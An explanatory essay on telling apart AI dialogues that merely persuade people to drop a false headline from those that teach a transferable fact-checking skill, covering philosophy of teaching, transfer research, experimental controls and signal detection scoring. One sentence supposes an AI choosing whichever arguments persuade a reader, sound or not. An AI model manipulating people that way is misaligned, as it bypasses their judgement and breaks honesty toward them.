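# Persuasion versus teaching: how to tell whether an AI dialogue changes a belief or builds a lasting skill

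## Changing a belief, learning a fact and gaining a skill

A correction dialogue is a conversation in which an AI gives a person reasons and evidence against a false claim that the person believes or is judging. Even a short dialogue can lower belief in that claim, sometimes for months. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether the person can afterwards judge a different claim without help. Philosophers described this contrast, as the difference between persuading and teaching, long before AI existed, and psychologists who study learning have spent decades working out how to measure a very similar one.

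In a hypothetical case, a woman reads the headline "Hospital overwhelmed after vaccine deaths" above a photograph of a crowded corridor, and puts the chance that it is true at 80 percent. She discusses it with an AI, which tells her the headline is false, explaining that the photograph comes from a flu outbreak in another country years earlier, the hospital's admissions that week were ordinary, and no other outlet carries the story. She lowers her estimate to 20 percent. A week later, without the AI, she sees a different false headline, about a new tax on rainwater tanks, with an invented quotation from a minister underneath.

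How well she judges the tax story depends on what happened in the conversation about the hospital. Perhaps she lowered her rating only because she trusts the AI and it said "false", and would have raised it just as readily had it said "true". Perhaps she learned the evidence and could now explain to a friend where the photograph came from and why the story fails. Or perhaps she learned a way to check claims, such as tracing a picture or quotation to where it first appeared, or leaving the page to see what other sources say about it, which researchers call lateral reading. Only a way to check claims will help her much with the rainwater tax story, because she can't defer without an AI to ask and the evidence about the hospital photograph has no bearing on taxes.

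The fall from 80 to 20 looks the same in all of these cases. It can also have mixed causes, since she might understand the point about the photograph but accept the one about the admission figures on trust. Deference is also hard to separate from knowledge. Unless she looks up the photograph herself, she has taken the AI's word for the evidence as well as the verdict, and asking her why the headline is false will show only that she can repeat the reasons. Researchers can learn more by letting the AI be wrong some of the time. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposal for how to run such studies, points out that a study can't show whether people rely on an assistant sensibly if its advice is always correct. When the advice is bad, people who weigh evidence should resist at least some of it, unlike people who just follow the AI's verdicts.

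### Persuading and teaching

Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925) contains an early version of the distinction. At 454c to 455a, Socrates gets Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, to agree that having learned something differs from having believed it, because a belief can be false and knowledge cannot. Both involve persuasion, since someone who teaches arithmetic also persuades pupils of what is odd and what is even. Socrates concludes that one sort of persuasion produces belief without knowledge and another produces knowledge, and Gorgias concedes that a speaker in a law court produces only belief.

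Socrates explains this without accusing the speaker of trickery. He says the speaker "could not in a short while instruct such a mass of people" in such important matters. A correction dialogue removes the problem of the large audience, since the AI talks to one person and can answer that person's own doubts, but the conversation is still short.

Gorgias later boasts that he has persuaded patients to take their medicine when their doctor could not. Such a patient gains a true belief and quite possibly better health, but knows no more about medicine than before. Someone who gives up a false belief on an AI's say-so gets a similar benefit, which is real but limited.

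Plato's division does not separate skill from knowledge of a fact, though his arithmetic example suggests why one might want to. A pupil who understands what makes a number odd and a reader who knows where one photograph was taken both have knowledge in Socrates' sense. But only the pupil can apply that knowledge to new cases, such as numbers the teacher never mentioned.

Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of education who wrote about teaching mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, emphasised how the teacher treats the learner. Bennett (1976), in *Teaching as Communication*, quotes him as distinguishing teaching from other ways of influencing people by "the giving of honest reasons". Scheffler contrasted teaching with propaganda, conditioning, suggestion and indoctrination, which try to change people while bypassing their judgement. Hare (2012), in *Reflections on the teacher's tasks*, reads Scheffler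 as requiring teachers to offer reasons they themselves find convincing and to let students challenge those reasons.

An AI that lays out its evidence and answers objections nearly meets the condition about challenge. The condition about sincerity is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether a language model finds anything convincing. But a system that picked whichever arguments were most likely to persuade a particular reader, sound or not, would presumably fail the sincerity condition on any interpretation.

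Even if an AI meets both conditions in full, the person may not have learned anything. Bennett reports an argument by the philosopher B. Othanel Smith that "I taught X to A" does not imply that A learned X, whereas "I sold X to A" does imply that A bought it. Gilbert Ryle made a related point by classing teaching as a task and learning as an achievement. A transcript of a dialogue can therefore show that the AI behaved as a good teacher would, but someone has to test the person to find out what they gained.

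Argument can also teach. The AI's case against the hospital headline is a good argument, and a person who follows it learns a fact, but she may still be no better at judging headlines. The medical-education paper *Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students* uses an old term, "inert knowledge", for knowledge that people have but cannot apply in new situations. Evidence that a dialogue works through honest reasons therefore counts against the charge of manipulation, but it has little bearing on whether the person gained a skill.

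The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) describes the view, citing Scheffler, that respecting students as rational agents requires teachers to cultivate their rationality, including their ability to think critically. By that standard, an AI that wins one argument fairly but leaves the person no better prepared for the next has done only part of a teacher's job.

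### Practice and what remains of it

Psychologists separate how well people do during practice from what they keep. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of several decades of experiments, define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during or immediately after practice, and learning as a relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as maintaining knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years, and transfer as the ability to apply them in situations unlike those of the training. For correction dialogues, retention is how much of the change in a person's judgement of a treated claim (one that the AI discussed with them) survives until a later test. Transfer is how the earlier practice affects their judgements of new claims, which they have not seen and the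 AI has not discussed.

A man checking news might rate twenty headlines with an AI's help and get eighteen right, then rate twenty new headlines of equal difficulty alone two weeks later and get twelve right. The first score measures his performance with the AI. How much of the second score reflects learning depends on how he would have done without the practice, so such experiments need a comparison group.

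Soderstrom and Bjork collect many results in which the people who did best in practice did worse later. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, participants learned to calculate the volumes of four differently shaped objects. One group finished all its problems on one shape before starting the next, while another worked through the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later. Baddeley and Longman found something similar among British postal workers learning to type postcodes. Workers who practiced in long daily sessions reached a given level in fewer days, but those who spread their practice out retained the skill better.

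Learning can also occur before it shows in performance. In an experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food and seemed to be learning nothing. When the experimenters began leaving food at the goal on day 11, the rats' errors soon fell to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start.

Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, criticised trainers for assuming that whatever speeds up improvement during training will also serve long-term performance and transfer. This research shows that a large immediate effect is weak evidence of what a person will be able to do a month later. It does not show that the effects of correction dialogues fade or fail to transfer, because none of it concerned false headlines and its participants generally practised for longer than most people would spend discussing a rumour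 with an AI.

The geometry result also suggests looking at whether the person or the AI chooses how to check a claim in a dialogue. Hare describes the philosopher John Passmore's distinction between exercises and problems. In a problem, the student has to work out which rule applies, or how to apply a rule already known to be relevant. Learners have to make that choice in mixed practice and when reading the news, because headlines don't come with instructions such as "trace the quotation". If an AI goes straight to the decisive check, the person gets no practice in choosing it.

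### How far a skill travels

Transfer comes in degrees. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, call it near when the contexts of learning and use are very similar, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine is much like the old one. They call it far when the contexts seem remote, as when a chess player applies the idea of controlling the centre to politics. They add that these notions are intuitive and not based on a strict measure of closeness.

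Trattner adapts the scale to fact-checking, with a middle step. Suppose that the woman in the example learned to trace a photograph to its source:

- Another vaccine story with a misleading photograph would test near transfer, because the subject and the kind of evidence are both familiar.
- A vaccine story that rests on a misused statistic would test intermediate transfer: the subject is the same and the evidence is of a different kind.
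- The rainwater tax would test far transfer. Tracing the minister's quotation to its source is the same strategy, in a new domain.

Near transfer is much more likely to occur than far transfer. Perkins and Salomon cite the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who tested the belief that Latin trains the mind and found that pupils who had taken it did no better in other subjects. They also describe experiments with puzzles that have the same logical structure but different stories. People who have learned to move rings between pegs usually fail to recognise the same puzzle when it involves monsters passing globes to one another. They can use what they know once someone points out the connection. Similarly, someone reading the news could know the right check but not realise that it applies to the tax story.

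Perkins and Salomon explain such findings by two mechanisms. On what they call the low road, familiar cues trigger well-practised routines, as when a car driver takes the wheel of a rented truck. On the high road, the learner deliberately extracts a general principle and looks for places to use it. The low road requires varied practice, and one conversation about one claim provides very little. If a correction dialogue does build a transferable skill, it seems more likely to do so by the high road, and the person would have to learn the general principle as well as whether the claim is true. Experiments by Gick and Holyoak are consistent with this: participants who gave the most complete and accurate summaries of the principle behind a first problem were the most successful at solving an analogous second one.

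In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that a century of dispute over far transfer had made almost no progress because researchers were comparing unlike things. They proposed nine dimensions for comparing cases of transfer. Three concern what a person carries over, and six concern context: the domain of knowledge, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose of the task, social setting and modality. They thought it was a mistake to look for a single effect size for far transfer.

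Under their scheme, a misinformation test that presents new headlines a week later changes the time and perhaps the subject matter, but not the purpose, because participants are again filling in a survey that asks whether a headline is true. People scrolling through their phones are not asked that question. Success in the survey is evidence of transfer across a week and across claims, but whether people also apply what they learned while scrolling needs to be tested separately.

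Combining two of these distinctions, treated versus new claims and immediate versus delayed tests, gives the four tests in the table below. The person must take each test unaided, meaning without the AI or any equivalent. Researchers may allow ordinary web search if they report it, because, as Trattner notes, judging with sources and judging without them are different abilities. The new claims must be more than reworded versions of the treated ones, since a reworded hospital story would test memory. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, which covers training in physiotherapy and medicine, describes a rest of a few hours or days as the usual way to let temporary effects fade. Trattner suggests waiting a week or two before a first delayed test, and reserves the term "epistemic transfer" for effects in the bottom right-hand cell.

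| | Immediate test | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated claim** | Whether the person's judgement of this claim has changed. Deference, knowledge and skill can all produce the change. | Retention: how much of the change has lasted. The person may remember the evidence, or only the verdict. |
| **New claim** | Whether anything carries over while the dialogue is fresh. This could be a way of checking or a passing mood of suspicion. | Whether an effect on new claims has lasted. This is the most direct evidence of a skill, if there is a suitable comparison group and the scoring separates discernment (telling true from false) from response bias (a general leaning towards "false" or "true"). |

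## What an experiment must compare

An experiment on what AI practice teaches needs a comparison group of similar people who spent the practice session differently. Trattner proposes a protocol for such experiments that specifies what the comparison group should do and when to test everyone. Trattner reports no results, but the protocol also works as a checklist for reading experiments that did not follow it.

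### The order of events

Suppose researchers recruit 800 adults to test a chatbot that discusses news headlines. Everyone first takes a baseline test, judging a set of headlines without the AI. Some people are already good at this, and knowing who they are lets the researchers detect smaller effects later. The baseline test also gives people a little practice, so all 800 have to take it under the same conditions.

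Researchers then randomly assign each person to one of four practice activities. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, politics and patience, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the practice. If researchers afterwards regroup people by how they used the AI, the groups may no longer be alike. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a framework for studying what students learn when they use AI, separates the condition that researchers assign from the thinking that people actually do. One person can click passively through a chatbot that gives only hints, while another carefully checks a chatbot's full answer. An experimenter who compares careful users with passive ones is therefore comparing different kinds of people as well as different ways of practising.

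Immediately after practice, people in the AI groups judge new headlines, with the AI available for some and unavailable for others, again chosen at random. This immediate test measures what the AI contributes while people have it.

In the delayed test, one or two weeks later, all the groups judge more new headlines without the AI. A test at one week can't show what lasts for a year, so Trattner recommends later tests for tools that people use repeatedly at work or in education. Trattner's follow-up paper, *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), proposes waiting months. At the end, the researchers tell participants which claims were false. If a false belief could hurt someone in the meantime, the researchers should correct it sooner and treat the correction as part of what they are testing.

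People learn from taking tests, so the immediate test can affect the delayed result. *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (2024) argues that people must actively rehearse and apply what they learned if training against misinformation is to last. In the chatbot experiment, the immediate test also gives the AI groups another round of advice. If they do well two weeks later, the practice session and the test may both have contributed. Trattner's remedy is to randomly assign half of each group to take the immediate test and half to skip it. The delayed results of those who skipped it show the effect of practice alone. This takes a lot of participants, so a smaller study could reasonably drop the immediate test and measure only the delayed effect.

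### Four ways to spend the practice session

The table gives the four practice conditions and the question that would go unanswered if researchers left each one out.

| Practice condition | What participants do | What researchers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI, answer first | Read the AI's verdict and explanation, then judge the headline. | What people retain from an AI that leads with its conclusion. |
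| AI, evidence first | Look at the evidence and commit to a judgement, then see the same verdict and explanation. | Whether a poor result comes from using AI at all or from this way of presenting its answer. |
| Practice without AI | Check comparable headlines with the same sources and no AI. | Whether the AI taught people more or less than the practice it replaced. |
| Unrelated activity | Spend the same amount of time on something else. | Whether any of the practice helped. |

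Researchers most often have to decide whether to include the last two, because each adds a group of people who never use the product under study. An experiment in *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the conclusions can depend on including both. The researchers tested a version of the Althea fact-checking system that guided people through the evidence and another that gave them a finished summary with a verdict. A third group read unrelated news, and a fourth searched the web. About ten days later, on claims that no participant had seen before, the guided group got 58.7 percent right, the summary group 60.8 percent, the news readers 61.4 percent and the searchers 77.1 percent.

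The AI groups trailed the searchers by 16 to 18 points, so a reader who saw only that comparison might conclude that the AI had damaged participants' judgement. Compared only with the news readers, AI practice would look harmless and useless, and the reader would have no reason to suspect that a different activity might have taught something. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the AI groups learned about as much as people who did no checking, and that searching did better. The evidence for searching is weaker because Churina and colleagues recruited the searchers later, as a separate batch, and did not randomly assign them alongside the others.

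Other studies have only some of these groups. The three-country trial in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) included a group that received no correction. A month-long MIT study of AI news dialogues did not follow a group without the AI, and Trattner gives this as a reason for caution about the decline the study found.

Practice without AI is hard to arrange fairly because people who use the AI learn the right answer after each headline, while people who practise alone may never learn it and could spend the session rehearsing their mistakes. If they then do worse on the delayed test, the main cause may be the lack of feedback rather than the lack of AI. Researchers therefore have to decide what feedback this group gets and report it. Trattner later suggested adding a condition that addresses the problem directly, in which participants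 see the same claims, the same evidence and the same explanation afterwards, and lack only the assistant's verdict.

The two AI conditions also differ in more than order. In the evidence-first version, people commit themselves before they see the answer, get a chance to revise, and probably work harder. If that group does better later, the designers have reason to prefer the evidence-first version as a whole, but they won't know which part of it mattered. Requiring people to choose a source or enter a first guess also doesn't prove that they read the evidence.

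### Two quantities

Trattner defines two numbers that such an experiment can estimate. The Epistemic Transfer Effect, or ETE, is the difference that one kind of practice makes to later unaided accuracy on new claims, compared with another kind. Let D(c) be 1 if a person judges a new claim correctly on the delayed test after practice c, and 0 if not, and let D(k) be the same for a comparison activity k. Then, with E standing for the average over people and claims,

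ETE(c, k) = E[D(c) − D(k)]

No one can go through both c and k for the first time, so this difference can't be observed for a single person. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average difference, because the k group's average score indicates what the c group would have averaged if they had done k. The estimate is one group's percentage correct minus the other's. Each ETE is specific to a delay, a distance between practised and new claims, a rule about which resources people may use, and a schedule of earlier tests. Two studies that differ in any of these can report different ETEs without contradicting each other.

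The second number is the Tool-Removal Cost, or TRC, which comes from the immediate test. Let N(c, AI) be 1 if a person who has done practice c judges a claim correctly with the AI available, and N(c, no AI) the same without it. Then

TRC(c) = E[N(c, AI) − N(c, no AI)]

ETE compares people who did different things earlier but take the same test, while TRC compares people with the same history who either have or don't have the AI now.

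A large TRC does not by itself show that people have become dependent on the AI or lost a skill, although the name suggests it does. Trattner half concedes that the name is unfortunate by saying that it is kept for continuity. Someone who multiplies large numbers far better with a calculator than without one need not have lost any skill at arithmetic by using it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues more generally that a fall in performance when the AI is withdrawn does not establish that using it made anyone less capable. To show that, researchers have to compare people with different histories of use, which ETE does and TRC does not.

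A TRC of 20 points can also come from different pairs of scores. People might get 90 percent with the AI and 70 without it, or 75 with it and 55 without. The second pair would come from a weaker tool or weaker users, so researchers should report both scores along with the difference. If the AI gives bad advice, TRC can be negative because people judge better once it is removed.

Neither number measures a person's improvement over time. Fan uses K0 for unaided ability before a period of AI use and K1 for unaided ability afterwards, and aims to measure the change, K1 − K0. This change also includes other influences, such as practice from the tests themselves or an easier final test. Researchers can remove these common influences by subtracting the average change in a randomly assigned comparison group. Because the groups start with the same K0 on average, the result is the difference in K1,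 which is an ETE. An ETE below zero need not mean that anybody got worse, since both groups may have improved, the AI group by less.

### One tool, two comparisons

Trattner gives a hypothetical example. On the delayed test, people who practised with the AI and people who practised without it both get 70 percent right, while people who did the unrelated activity get 60 percent. On the immediate test, having the AI adds 20 points.

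The TRC is 20 whichever comparison group one has in mind, but there are two ETEs:

| Comparison group | Its delayed accuracy | ETE of AI practice | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI | 70% | 70 − 70 = 0 points | Verification on loan |
| Unrelated activity | 60% | 70 − 60 = +10 points | Gain in capability |

"Verification on loan" is Trattner's term for a tool that clearly helps people while they have it but leaves them judging no better than the comparison group once it is gone. In the example, the term applies when users are compared with people who practised alone. Users still learned something, since they finished ten points ahead of people who did not practise at all.

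Which row matters depends on what people would do without the tool. For a school deciding whether to replace an hour of source-checking exercises with an hour of chatbot dialogue, the relevant ETE is the zero in the first row, and the teacher might choose based on cost or pupils' preference. For someone who would otherwise have spent the time scrolling, it is the ten points in the second row. A company could quote the second row to call its product educational, and a critic could quote the first to say that the product adds nothing lasting, and both would be reporting the experiment correctly.

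If practice without AI had led to 78 percent, the ETE relative to that practice would be −8. Trattner would call this a relative transfer penalty because the AI group still gained compared with no practice, but less than it could have. The effect would be harmful in the ordinary sense only if the AI group scored below the people who did the unrelated activity. Even then, researchers would need comparable tests at the beginning and end to show that AI users had declined.

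These readings also hold only if the differences are real. Unlike an exact zero in a made-up table, an observed difference near zero may come from a study too small to detect an effect.

### Claims and resources

Suppose every participant judges headlines from set A at baseline and from set B two weeks later, and average accuracy falls from 68 to 61 percent. The participants may have got worse, or set B may be harder. Researchers can keep a difference in difficulty from looking like change over time by rotating the sets, so that half the participants start with A and finish with B while the other half do the reverse. Fixed sets distort the ETE less, because all the groups judge the same headlines on the delayed test. But they still tie the result to those particular headlines, and researchers couldn't tell whether the practice happened to suit set B.

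The number of different claims matters for a similar reason. Researchers who want to generalize about headlines need a reasonable sample of them, and Trattner warns that recruiting more people can't fully make up for having too few headlines. The follow-up in the Althea experiment contained five new claims, so a single odd one accounted for a fifth of everybody's score.

The test should not include reworded versions of practised claims, such as "Wards full as jab fatalities mount" for the hospital story. Researchers can use software to flag overlaps in wording and meaning, and human reviewers should look for any it misses.

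Researchers have to decide in advance which resources people may use on the delayed test and allow every group the same ones, because one group might be better at judging than another only when both have sources.

A rule against using tools is hard to enforce when participants take the test at home. Fan describes data from 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform, where students' scores on supervised retention tests fell after the release of ChatGPT while their unsupervised scores rose. The obvious suspicion is that some unsupervised students were using the chatbot. A delayed test of headline judgement has the same problem, and it could affect some groups more than others. In the Althea experiment, the searchers' first session invited them to use "any websites, tools, or strategies" they normally would. After that, they might be readier than the news readers to look up a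 claim on a test meant to be taken without tools, and those who did would score well without having become better at judging headlines. The instruction also allowed them to consult a chatbot during the practice session, so some of the group meant to practise without AI may have used it.

A comparison between aided and unaided work should also vary only whether the AI is available. Fan reanalysed the records of 181 university students and found much higher marks on assignments, where AI was available, than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap does not measure how much the AI contributed. TRC avoids this problem by using one kind of task and randomising when the AI is available.

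### People who don't come back

Random assignment makes groups comparable on the day of assignment. Two weeks later, some people have dropped out, and those who return may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 people would average 60 percent on the delayed test. If the 30 weakest, who would have averaged 45, find the study tedious and leave, the other 70 will average about 66. The group's average has risen by six points though nobody has learned anything. If another group loses fewer of its weak members, the experiment will show a difference between the groups even if neither activity taught anything.

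Trattner therefore wants researchers to define the effect for everyone they assigned, report how many people each group lost, and show how the result would change under plausible assumptions about the missing scores. Similar return rates are only weak evidence that the groups are still comparable, because one group could lose its weakest members and another its busiest. Researchers can recruit extra people to make up for expected losses, but this doesn't remove the bias. If they need 300 people per group at the end and expect 80 percent to return, they should start with at least 375 per group.

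In the Althea experiment, between 67 and 75 percent of the news readers and AI users returned, compared with 45.8 percent of the searchers. The searchers might therefore have scored higher because people who were bad at searching dropped out. Churina and colleagues ran a deliberately harsh test of this by removing the top 32 to 38.5 percent of the searchers' scores, depending on the comparison, to mimic a group that had kept more of its weaker members. The searchers' average fell from 77.1 percent to between 63 and 67 percent, which was still higher than the other groups' averages, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. The searchers' advantage is therefore plausible but much less certain than the 16-point gap suggests.

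Researchers can create the same bias by excluding people after the experiment has started. In one experiment in Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on fraction problems with or without an AI, and the researchers removed those who failed basic ones. Weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by submitting the AI's answers. The final sample contained 185 people with AI and 120 without. The researchers acknowledge that the AI group may have kept more people of low ability, which would lower its unaided scores even if using the AI had no effect. They could have avoided this by checking ability before assigning people to groups, or by using a check that nobody could pass with help.

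### When a difference is too small to matter

Claiming verification on loan partly means claiming that two groups ended up the same, which an ordinary significance test can't support. The test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. When the data would not be surprising, many researchers write that there was "no effect". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. The difference may be negligible, or it may be large and the study too small or too noisy to detect it.

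A comparison of heart rates in two small groups of people illustrates the problem. The difference was not significant (p = 0.28), but the result was inconclusive. The researchers had decided that only differences above three beats per minute mattered, and the data could not rule out one that large. Someone could easily misreport this result as showing that heart rate "did not differ".

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that two groups do not differ meaningfully. Researchers first choose bounds, the largest difference in either direction that they consider too small to matter. They then test the hypothesis that the true difference lies above the upper bound and the hypothesis that it lies below the lower one. If they can reject both, they may call the groups equivalent for practical purposes. This procedure is called two one-sided tests, and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens,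 2017) is a guide to it for psychologists. At the usual 5 percent level, the whole 90 percent confidence interval must lie inside the bounds. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each of the two tests leaves 5 percent at its own end.

Suppose researchers decide that a difference of less than five points in delayed accuracy doesn't matter. If the 90 percent interval for the ETE runs from −2 to +3, AI practice and the comparison activity are equivalent by that standard. If it runs from −9 to +2, the researchers have shown neither a significant difference nor equivalence. If it runs from +1 to +3, there is a difference, but it is too small to matter.

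The result of an equivalence test depends on its bounds, and no formula supplies them. A two-point difference might matter to a platform with a hundred million users but not to a teacher with thirty pupils. Researchers have to justify their choice and make it before seeing the data, since almost any two groups are equivalent within wide enough bounds. Narrower bounds require larger samples, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Trattner calculates from simulated data that a test of 18 claims would need about 530 people per condition for a margin of two points and about 2,100 for a margin of one point.

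The same distinction applies to the dropout figures from Althea. Searchers who returned had averaged 75.8 percent in the first session, and those who left had averaged 71.0. Because the gap was not significant (p = 0.154), Churina and colleagues took it as evidence that the better fact-checkers had not been more likely to stay. But their figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval that includes gaps of up to about 11 points, so they are weak evidence that the people who returned and those who left were alike.

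Having four groups also raises the chance of a false positive. Two AI versions and two comparison activities give four comparisons, even before subgroups and later follow-ups are counted. If there were no real effects and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5 percent level would be nearly one in five. Trattner asks researchers either to name one main comparison in advance or to adjust for the number they make. Researchers also have to decide how to score the answers, since plain accuracy can hide a general tendency to answer "false". Signal detection theory can separate that tendency from the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

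### A study of 552 adults

Trattner reports some results from a collaborative study of health claims to show why these details matter. The study departs from the protocol in several places. The researchers randomly assigned 552 US adults to an answer-first AI, an evidence-first AI, or practice with sources and no AI. Each person practised on ten claims. The AI's verdicts were fixed in advance and always correct, so the study can't show how people would handle bad advice. After a median of eight days, 474 people (86 percent) came back and judged sixteen new claims, with evidence cards to read but no AI answer.

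Trattner compares the two AI versions on this delayed test. The evidence-first group did worse, although having to think before seeing the answer might have been expected to help. The odds ratio, which is this group's odds of a correct answer divided by the answer-first group's, was 0.791, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.624 to 1.002. If the answer-first group had got 70 percent right, for example, the estimate would correspond to about 65 percent for the evidence-first group, with an interval from about 59 to 70 percent.

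The result falls just short of significance (p = 0.052). The interval includes both no effect and a deficit of about ten points, so the result doesn't establish that asking for a judgement first harms learning or that it makes no difference. The researchers also ran an equivalence test with bounds of five percentage points, which was inconclusive. The study does give some reason to doubt that this evidence-first design had a large advantage over the answer-first one. The study doesn't show why, because the two versions differed in how often people committed themselves, revised and received feedback, as well as in when the answer appeared.

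The immediate test can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of order, because everyone had the AI for the first four claims and lost it for the last four. The answer-first group got 88.6 percent right with the AI and 69.2 percent without it, while the evidence-first group got 92.1 and 64.3 percent. These gaps of about 19 and 28 points resemble TRCs, and read that way they would suggest that the evidence-first version left people relying more on the AI. But if people grew tired and would have dropped five points by the second half anyway, a gap of 19 would overstate the AI's contribution by five. If the first four claims taught them something, the gap would understate the AI's contribution. The researchers shuffled the order of the claims, which evened out their difficulty, but they also needed to shuffle when people had the AI.

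The study had no group that did an unrelated activity, and it used the same set of claims in each phase for everyone. Comparing the AI groups with the people who practised from sources could therefore show whether one kind of practice worked better than another, but not whether any of them helped people judge new health claims better than an unrelated activity would have.

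## How to score the answers

The share of false headlines a person catches is a poor measure of skill, because it rises both when people get better at telling true from false and when they merely become more suspicious. Someone who answers "false" to every headline will catch every false one. A correction dialogue could make people more skilled or just more suspicious. The woman who learned that the hospital photograph came from another country might start tracing pictures to their source, or she might conclude that most news is invented. To find out which, researchers have to include true headlines in the test and count how many she wrongly rejects.

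### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate skill from suspicion. The hit rate, H, is the share of false headlines that a person labels false, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of true headlines that the person labels false. Suspicion raises both rates, while skill widens the gap between them.

The theory assumes that every headline gives the reader some impression of falseness, weak or strong. In the standard version, these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for true headlines and one for false headlines, with the false ones centred higher. The reader has a cut-off and answers "false" whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

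d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

On a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.674 and z(0.30) is about −0.524. Both d′ and c are in standard deviations. Someone with a d′ of 0 can't tell true from false at all. A c of 0 means no leaning, a negative c means a leaning towards "false", and a positive c means one towards "true".

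The figures in this table are illustrative. They describe one person before and after a training course.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines called false (H) | 75% | 85% |
| True headlines called false (F) | 30% | 44% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.674 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.20 | 1.036 − (−0.151) ≈ 1.19 |
| Bias (c) | −(0.674 − 0.524)/2 ≈ −0.08 | −(1.036 − 0.151)/2 ≈ −0.44 |

The person's ability to tell true from false has not changed. Their cut-off for calling a headline false has moved, so they catch more falsehoods but also reject 44 percent of true headlines instead of 30. A researcher who looked only at the false headlines would report a ten-point improvement.

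Plain accuracy isn't enough to judge the course, because it depends on what share of the test headlines are false. If half are false, this person's accuracy falls from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. If three-quarters are false, it rises from about 74 to 78 percent, and the course looks like a success. If only one in ten is false, it drops from about 71 to 59 percent. That last mix may be the closest to ordinary life, since most people see more true news than false, as Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*.

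Many researchers instead subtract one rate from the other, or subtract the average rating of false headlines from that of true ones, and call the result discernment. This is better than ignoring true headlines, but suspicion can still distort the score. In the example, H − F falls from 45 to 41 points although d′ is stable. The score can also rise without any gain in skill. A person might at first call 50 percent of false headlines and 12 percent of true ones false, and later 75 percent and 30 percent. Their score would rise from 38 to 45 points, while d′ stayed at about 1.2. Because of this problem, the misinformation researchers Altay and Pfänder announced a meta-analysis in 2025 that would rescore the experiments in this field with signal detection methods.

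The formula for d′ has two weaknesses. The two bell curves may differ in width, in which case a change in bias can also change d′. And z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so a person who makes no mistakes on the true headlines has no finite score. A common remedy is to add half a false alarm to the number of false alarms and one to the number of headlines. On a test with three true headlines, a perfect record then counts as a false-alarm rate of 0.5 out of 4, or 12.5 percent, so the correction strongly affects the score.

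Researchers who collect ratings on a scale can avoid assuming equal bell curves. They treat each point on the scale as the cut-off, work out H and F for each, and plot the pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that the person rates a randomly chosen false headline as falser than a randomly chosen true one, counting ties as half. A d′ of 1.2 corresponds to an area of about 0.80.

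### The dispute over inoculation games

Psychologists have long argued about this in connection with games meant to "inoculate" players against misinformation. In the best known, Bad News, the player spends about 15 minutes as a producer of fake news, gathering followers with six techniques such as impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. The hope is that practice with a weakened dose of manipulation will transfer to real news. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before, and the researchers concluded that the game helped people spot misinformation.

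Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19. In one of those papers, the original researchers had collected ratings of true news and not reported them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the area under the ROC curve to measure discrimination, along with a separate index of bias. Players' discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations, but comparison groups, who had played Tetris or done nothing, improved by 0.09. The difference of 0.08 was not significant. The shift towards answering "false" was 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 in the comparison groups, and that difference was significant. (They count a true headline called true as a hit, so their "more conservative responding" means more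 answers of "false".)

The paper's title overstates the pooled result. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the difference in discrimination, so a modest benefit is still possible. The evidence that suspicion increased is stronger.

One study of 13,564 players did show a small gain in discrimination between true and false headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the gain to the headlines used. The two true headlines were obviously reliable, while the false ones, which the study's researchers had invented, were more ambiguous. Players who had only become more suspicious would therefore still believe the true headlines but lower their ratings of the false ones.

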